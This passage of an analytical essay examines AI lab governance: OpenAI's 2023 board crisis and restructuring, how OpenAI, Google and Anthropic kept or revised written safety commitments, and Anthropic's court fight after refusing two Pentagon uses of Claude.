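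On 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back and give up most of their seats. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 29 November, when Altman said Sutskever would also leave the board.

Accounts differ on how far Microsoft brought this about. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Musk's lawyer called Nadella instrumental in the reinstatement, while Nadella denied demanding it and said he was trying to stabilise OpenAI. Nadella acknowledged vetoing some proposed directors and approving others. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one. These accounts could all be true, because Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff and so didn't need to demand the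 reinstatement.

### Three explanations

Each of the usual explanations implies a different answer to what would have kept Altman out.

| Explanation | What decided the outcome | What would have had to be different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culture beat structure | Staff's attachment to Altman and the company | Staff who trusted the board at least as much as they trusted Altman |
| The structure was badly built | A small, inexperienced board with no hold on staff or computing power | A better-prepared board with executives on its side and its own supply of computing power |
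| Money decided | Employees' shares and Microsoft's offer | No share sale to lose and no rich company ready to hire everyone |

#### Culture beat structure

This reading best fits the board's legal position. No court or shareholder vote overruled the directors. They gave way because the staff refused to work for them, and a charter can't stop people from resigning.

However, it's hard to say which shared norm prevailed. Sutskever, a founder who had been at OpenAI for eight years, testified that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Since someone who knew the culture that well didn't foresee the revolt, outsiders should be careful about drawing conclusions about the culture from it.

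People also supported Altman's return for different reasons. Murati said he had sown distrust among executives, but she wanted him to stay because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Sutskever said he had signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, and he called the vote to reinstate Altman a "Hail Mary". Two of Altman's sharpest internal critics thus supported his return without having changed their minds about his honesty. They shared his admirers' belief that OpenAI had to survive. That belief may well have been part of the culture, but holding it didn't mean caring less about safety. The letter's signatories themselves accused the board of undermining the mission.

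#### The structure was badly built

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They expected his dismissal to ease internal management problems and didn't foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever agreed that the board had rushed, and blamed its inexperience in "board matters".

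Sutskever's deposition also shows how little checking he had done. The memo claimed that Altman had been pushed out of the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never asked that executive about it. He named several people in the memo whom the directors might want to interview, but he couldn't say whether anyone had done so. When staff and Microsoft asked for proof, the board was relying heavily on material from one executive who now wanted Altman back.

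The board also had very little power beyond dismissing the chief executive. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology. If the staff had moved there, they could have continued similar work, and the directors would have kept legal control of an organisation with almost no employees.

The main problem with this reading is that the directors had a reason to hurry. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he discussed with Altman removing her from the board. If a friend of Altman's had replaced her, the board would have split three to three. The procedure WilmerHale found lacking, a proper inquiry with notice to stakeholders and a hearing for Altman, would have given him time to seek that outcome and might therefore have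 prevented any decision.

People can also say of any failed structure that it should have been built better, so this explanation is convincing only if it specifies a structure that investors would have accepted in 2023 and that would have withstood Microsoft's offer.

#### Money decided

The best evidence for this reading is the testimony of Toner, one of the board members who gave way. She testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Microsoft had a lot to protect. A January 2023 memo to its directors had set a target return of $92 billion on its investment.

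The staff also had money at stake, but their motives are harder to establish. More than nine in ten signed, so there is almost no variation to study. If people with many shares had signed more often than recent recruits with few, that would suggest money mattered, but nobody has published a breakdown. Leaving for Microsoft also need not have been a sacrifice, since Microsoft might have compensated them for the shares they gave up.

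Some facts don't fit a purely financial explanation. The independent directors owned no shares and still reversed their decision. Sutskever owned shares but testified that he wasn't worried about losing them. He may be right, though people can misjudge their own motives. His lawyer told him not to say how much the shares were worth, but by May 2026 his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Altman said he could have made a lot of money and had an easier life at Microsoft, according to California Insider.

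The order of events suggests that money made the revolt much stronger but didn't start it. Senior people resigned on the first evening, before Microsoft had offered anything, and Nadella said he made the offer because others were about to follow.

The explanations seem more complementary than competing. The staff threatened to leave, Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, and the board had no good reply. Microsoft's offer probably mattered most. Without it, 700 people would have had to find new jobs separately or wait for Altman to raise money and buy computing power, and the board would have had weeks to win some of them back. This partly supports the fear of amoral drift, though the pressure came from a partner protecting its investment, not from shareholders voting for profit.

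The board's duty to the mission did not stop it from giving way. Toner described the decision as a judgement about how best to pursue that mission. If directors believe the mission needs the company to survive, anyone who can credibly threaten to destroy the company can make them back down. They can hold out only if they are willing to let the company collapse, and when Toner raised that possibility, her ally on the board disagreed.

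### What OpenAI rebuilt

Taylor and Summers oversaw WilmerHale's review, which took three months and covered more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". In March 2024 the board expressed full confidence in him and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

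These directors knew far more about running large organisations than their predecessors, but less about AI risk. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that this had worried her. Nadella said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he didn't think the challenge was safety. That choice makes sense if the problem in 2023 was a badly run board, but it doesn't help a board judge whether a model is dangerous.

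Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company broke up their team, which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee the same month. Altman was one of its first members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September 2024, when Kolter became chair and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied.

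In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. The restructuring closed in October 2025 and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% and Microsoft 27%.

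The attorneys general agreed not to oppose it on several conditions. These include the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors, its safety committee's power to halt a release, and the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security. OpenAI also accepted three others:

- The safety committee's chair can attend meetings of the company's board but can't be a member of it.
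- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must come from outside the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI met the condition on outside directors about a month before the deadline, when Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, but it has so far done no more than the condition requires. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, told the jury that the Foundation was only nominally in charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He pointed out that it had hired its first employees a month before the trial. Molo was arguing a case, but a foundation without its own staff does have to rely on the company for most of its information.

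| Weakness in 2023 | What changed | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six directors, so a few empty seats decided who had a majority | The Foundation has 11 directors | Most of them also sit on the company's board |
| Little experience of running boards | Directors who have led large companies and charities | Few specialists in AI safety |
| Reliance on Altman for information | A hotline, and a committee that can ask for data | Managers still choose much of what the directors see |
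| No strong power short of dismissal | The committee can halt a single model | Nobody has seen it do so against open resistance |
| Staff could leave together | No condition addresses this | Employees' shares are worth far more than in 2023 |
| Dependence on Microsoft | OpenAI buys computing power from several suppliers | Microsoft owns more of the company than the Foundation does |

The power to halt a model's release is probably the most useful of these changes. Directors can now stop a release without removing a popular chief executive, and employees are less likely to resign over a delay than over the chief executive's dismissal. The committee also acts on a specific test result, which is easier to explain to staff than a pattern of behaviour.

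Microsoft gained from the restructuring. Its original agreements gave it no rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. According to Piedmont Exedra, the restructuring gave Microsoft those rights and removed the cap on its returns.

The conditions may also cover less than they seem to. In 2023 the directors' duty to the mission applied to every decision. Today the company's directors have to put the mission first only on safety and security, and on other matters they can weigh it against stockholders' interests. WilmerHale concluded that the 2023 dismissal wasn't about safety. If today's directors wanted to dismiss a chief executive because they couldn't trust what he told them, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that they didn't have to put the mission first in that decision.

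## Whether written safety promises hold when they become costly

A duty to put the mission first leaves directors a lot of room to argue about what it requires. A specific written promise should leave less, since outsiders can compare its wording with what the lab did when keeping the promise went against its interests. The table compares the two for eight promises by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The last row covers a model that Anthropic held back although no promise required it to.

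| Promise | Cost of keeping it | What happened | Who decided | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of its computing power for research on controlling very capable AI | Processors that other teams wanted | The team reportedly never came close to 20% | OpenAI's executives | None in public |
| OpenAI, 2023: set safeguards before releasing a dangerous model | Delay while rivals sell | In 2025 OpenAI added an exception for riskier releases by rivals, with no publicly known use | OpenAI | A careless rival changes the overall risk |
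| Google, 2014: an ethics board for DeepMind | Some control over a unit it paid for | DeepMind's bid for independence failed in 2021 | Google | No detailed reason in public |
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Military contracts | Google withdrew the pledge in 2025 | Google's executives | Global competition and national security |
| Google, 2023: a safety report with each major model | Perhaps a few weeks | Gemini 2.5 Pro's came three weeks late | Google | The release was experimental |
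| Anthropic, 2023: test models for dangerous abilities every three months | Staff time | Three days late in 2024, after which Anthropic extended the interval to six months | Anthropic | More time allowed better tests |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Losing ground to rivals | Anthropic dropped the pledge in 2026 | Its board, on management's proposal | Pausing alone might not make the world safer |
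| Anthropic, 2023: stricter safeguards for models that could help make biological weapons | "Reasonable", by its own account | It applied them to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 | Anthropic's management | It couldn't rule out the danger |
| Anthropic, 2026: no promise covered Claude Mythos Preview | Sales to the general public | Only selected organisations got access | Anthropic's management | The model's hacking ability |

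### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than humans. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

The pledge specified an amount of computing power but no schedule for providing it. In May 2024 Fortune reported that staff had discussed whether it meant an equal amount each year or very little until the last year. The amount was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by that July, it would owe the team 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the whole company was using 500 units a year by the end, the team's share would be 1%.

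About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that its budget never came close to 20%, and that executives repeatedly refused its requests for more processors. Leike resigned that month, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and soon joined Anthropic. After he resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team, with more than three years of the pledge left, and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. OpenAI has not published how much the team received, so the claim that OpenAI broke the pledge rests mostly on anonymous sources, though Leike's complaint about computing power supports it.

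By then Sutskever, the pledge's most powerful supporter, had lost his board seat after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman. No written rule entitled the team to processors, so the pledge may always have depended on his standing.

### Google's promises

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they worried about who would control their technology, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board. The founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, possibly of the kind nonprofits use. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff in April 2021 that the talks had failed, according to the Wall Street Journal. Instead, a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. The founders had little bargaining power, because they had already sold the company and it couldn't cover its own costs. DeepMind lost about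 £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It withdrew both commitments in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, another Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles promised human oversight and respect for international law, which are much easier to reconcile with military work. The original pledge lasted almost seven years, but Google had made it under pressure from staff, and nothing prevented the company from withdrawing it once that pressure had faded.

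The promise to publish safety reports was much easier to keep. In July 2023 Google and other companies told the White House that they would publish a report covering safety tests with every significant new model they released to the public. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short report on 16 April. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international commitments, while Google said it was meeting them.

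Google's explanation is weak because the promise contained no exception for experimental releases. If Google had finished its tests before the launch, publishing the results on time would have been a small burden. The burden of keeping a promise therefore can't alone explain which promises are broken.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. In April 2025 OpenAI revised it to allow weaker safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Before weakening its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm that release, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. The same revision removed AI persuasion from the catastrophic risks that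 the framework covers.

A reasonable argument for the exception is that withholding dangerous help from OpenAI's users protects very few people if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. But the exception also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. If a rival has safeguards of strength 2, OpenAI could reduce its own from 8 to 3 and still meet the condition of being stronger than its rival. Other labs with similar exceptions could then weaken their safeguards too.

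In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies and found that several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let them all weaken their standards together. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken its promise.

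### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy was built on if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further if a model reached a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, with ASL-2 for its models at the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

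Even the first version had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was passing one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to act. The pledge had therefore depended on rivals' behaviour for over a year before Anthropic dropped it, though many people remembered it as absolute.

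Anthropic also made smaller changes as particular commitments came due. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short during the first year. Besides the tests that were three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

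Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections, but it changed its earlier commitment to make later models secure against theft by governments into a recommendation for the industry.

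Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
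- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

If Anthropic is level with a rival whose safeguards are poor, neither situation applies, so the policy doesn't require a delay, however dangerous Anthropic thinks its own model is. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts something similar, because the leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

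### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to put in place. Its example was the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND, which RAND itself considered out of reach without help from national security agencies.

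A collective action problem lies behind these. If Anthropic paused while careless developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do research on the leading models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. A member of Anthropic's board preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

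The board member's image is an odd choice against the pledge. In the Odyssey, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. A pledge to pause is useful for the same reason. Anthropic's leaders knew in 2023 they would face strong competition, and the emergency exception shows they had thought about reckless rivals. They could still have learned that the competition was worse than they expected, or that governments would do less.

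thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had relied, and that this will make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. In thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also thanks the company for admitting openly that it wouldn't keep them. In the second part of the post, thezvi describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

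Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to support it on balance. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause when required, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to play down how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also credited Anthropic with another argument for the change, which was that the company had a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold because the consequences were burdensome.

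This is a good argument for withdrawing a promise openly rather than breaking it quietly, but a weaker one for withdrawing it at all. Williams and Freund themselves point out that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while justifying the model's release won't have the same effect. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before anyone could find out which side was right.

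On the day the new version took effect, the US defence secretary gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax Anthropic's limits on military use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The timing raised another suspicion, that this ultimatum had prompted the rewrite, but the military limits are in a different policy, and a rewrite of this size must have begun much earlier.

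Anthropic has amended the policy four more times since, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the group of employees who must receive fully unredacted reports from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now also includes a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its formal commitments don't cover.

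Anthropic seems to have kept the new promises so far. Version 3.0 requires a risk report every three to six months, and the company published an initial one in February and its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met in October a goal for automated testing of its safeguards, almost three months early. These are real achievements, but Anthropic chose goals it expected to reach, and none of them required it to hold back a product.

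### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had applied them. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's testers had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. The company hadn't established that the model crossed the threshold for those safeguards, but it couldn't rule it out.

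The written policy probably made a difference here. Since October 2024 it had required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, so doubt favoured caution. Anthropic also published its safeguard plans that month, and it says the policy led it to develop the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Those filters take computing power, and in early 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that a research version added about 24% to the cost of running a model.

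But Anthropic also changed the rule shortly before it had to comply. The security half of ASL-3 is meant to stop people from stealing the model, and it originally made an exception only for the most capable insiders working for a government. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that a few employees who might steal the model added little. That may well be true, but Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion months earlier, and the timing suggests that it might not have met the old standard by the release date.

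Anthropic therefore mostly kept its promise with Opus 4, and it could bear the burden of doing so. We can't tell from this case whether the company acted because of the rule or because of its leaders' preferences, since the people who wrote the rule also wanted the safeguards.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to separating them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 had removed the policy's references to cyber operations, and even the old version had no formal threshold for them. Anthropic said the policy had not required the restriction.

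No written safety rule explains this decision, so it must have come from the judgement of Anthropic's leaders. Self-interest may have influenced them. Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and angry customers if its model had enabled a wave of hacking, and the announcement brought it a great deal of publicity. Some observers also suspected that it lacked the computing power to offer such a large model to everyone, in which case it gave up less revenue than it seemed to. Still, Anthropic could presumably have sold the model more widely at a high price, and it published its reason at the time. This is decent evidence that a lab's leaders can be more cautious than their own rules require.

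Amodei (2026) made a broader claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't. The two cases here fit thezvi's description better than Amodei's.

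### What separates kept promises from broken ones

The precision of a promise seems to affect how it fails more than whether it fails. OpenAI never had to admit breaking its 20% pledge, because nobody could say exactly how much computing power the team should have had by May 2024. Anthropic's testing interval was specific enough that the company could report being three days late, although it also called the interval's definition ambiguous. When a clear promise becomes inconvenient, the company is more likely to amend it, as Google did with its promise on weapons and Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Clear promises are still better than vague ones, because the public at least learns that something has changed.

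How much a lab must give up to keep a promise matters more. Anthropic kept its promise on ASL-3 safeguards, which was a manageable burden, and withdrew the one that might have made it lose its place among the leading labs. Google's late report is the main exception. Reporting on time would have been a small burden, but no one had the power to penalise Google for being late.

Very few of these promises had an outside checker who could act on a breach. The clearest exception is the attorneys general's condition on outside directors for OpenAI's Foundation, which OpenAI met on time. But appointing two people took little sacrifice, so this doesn't show that an outside checker could make a lab keep a promise that required a large one.

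In nearly every case, the company that made the promise could also rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust cannot veto changes, but it can elect a majority of the board. Dissolving the trust would remove that check, but doing so is difficult. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), it requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights.

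No case here shows what a lab does when a promise is expensive to keep and the lab can't rewrite it. California's SB 53 partly creates those conditions. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what would count as a violation. A company that raised $81.3 billion from its listing could easily pay such a fine, and it could avoid one by amending the framework first. Requiring a waiting period before a weaker version took effect would close that loophole, because the old promise would still apply to the models the company was about to release.

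Anthropic may soon provide another test. According to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. That speedup resembles the policy's definition of a highly capable model, but the definition uses a different baseline, and Anthropic revised it in April and July. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, stated that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its listing. If that part concerns AI research, the promises to delay could become relevant for the first time.

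One of Anthropic's two new promises is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay, and that the company had delayed training its next model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. The promise is at least precise, and evaluators inside the company might be able to check whether Anthropic keeps it, but Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it.

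The other promise is much larger. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control. Taken literally, this is close to the pledge the company dropped in February, without the exception for rivals. But he made this promise in a speech, and Anthropic's written policy still commits the company to much less.

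## Whether a lab can refuse a government

A government can press a lab harder than an investor or a rival can, because it is a customer that can also issue orders. In February 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it. The dispute went to court, so it is unusually well documented. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

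### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military did with the model and had no technical means of stopping it. The Pentagon did not seem worried by any of this. While the bans were in force, it gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

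That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. He defended the weapons ban by saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be so grave, and the surveillance ban by saying that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Better models could make the weapons argument obsolete, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

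Michael later said on CNBC, on 20 November 2026, that Anthropic also bars battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may be reading the ban on autonomous warfare very broadly, but the undisputed facts in Lin's ruling include only the two bans.

### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile,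 since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential.

On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power, so Anthropic risked much more than one contract.

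The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". The ruling doesn't show which side had moved, so Anthropic's private position may have been more flexible than its public one.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

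| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and one designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Three judges refused to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | The judges upheld the other designation, 2–1 |
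| 13 October | Appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asked for a rehearing |
| 18 November | Appeals court, Washington | The government asked the full court to refuse |

The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. The memo relied heavily on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott. She also pointed out that Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years while the Pentagon praised its work.

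The law before the appeals court is broader, covering the risk that "any person" will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counts training a model to decline certain tasks as manipulating it. The judges had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but they said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

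The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov once it was running on military systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply altered updates.

The judges' readings of the two laws are compatible, but they disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the Pentagon retaliated because Anthropic had criticised it publicly. The appeals court thought the contract was the cause, since the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. If Lin is right, a lab may be able to refuse safely as long as it does so quietly. That would make labs harder to judge from outside, because a quiet refusal leaves no public record.

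Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading lets the government blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful limits the government dislikes. Anthropic similarly argued in its request for a rehearing that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As far as is publicly known, the full court has not yet decided whether to rehear the case.

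The surviving ban applies only to Pentagon work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic within weeks. The break was slower than the rhetoric suggested, since the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and other agencies worked with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview throughout the spring.

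### What the refusal cost

The documented contract was fairly small. It was worth at most $100 million a year, and its full value of $200 million was less than 0.2% of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June 2026.

The wider losses are harder to estimate. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". A company asking a court for help has a reason to choose high figures, but the government didn't rebut them. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the blacklisting. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* notes that the appeals court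 credited evidence of cancelled contracts and departing customers, even though it refused to help in April.

Lin's injunction then stopped most of the measures after a month, so the actual loss is probably well above the value of the Pentagon agreement but below the forecast. The loss was also small compared with the company's growth. The appeals court doubted that the label had done much harm, because Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion after the exclusion. Anthropic might still have grown faster without the dispute.

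Anthropic's resolve should be judged by the loss it risked, though, not the loss it suffered. When Amodei refused, he couldn't know that a judge would step in, and he had been told that the government might cut the company off from everyone who works with the Pentagon. Anthropic could also have signed, and it had recorded its reasons for refusing in emails weeks before the outcome. Few other decisions by an AI lab so clearly meet all three conditions for having resisted pressure.

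### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

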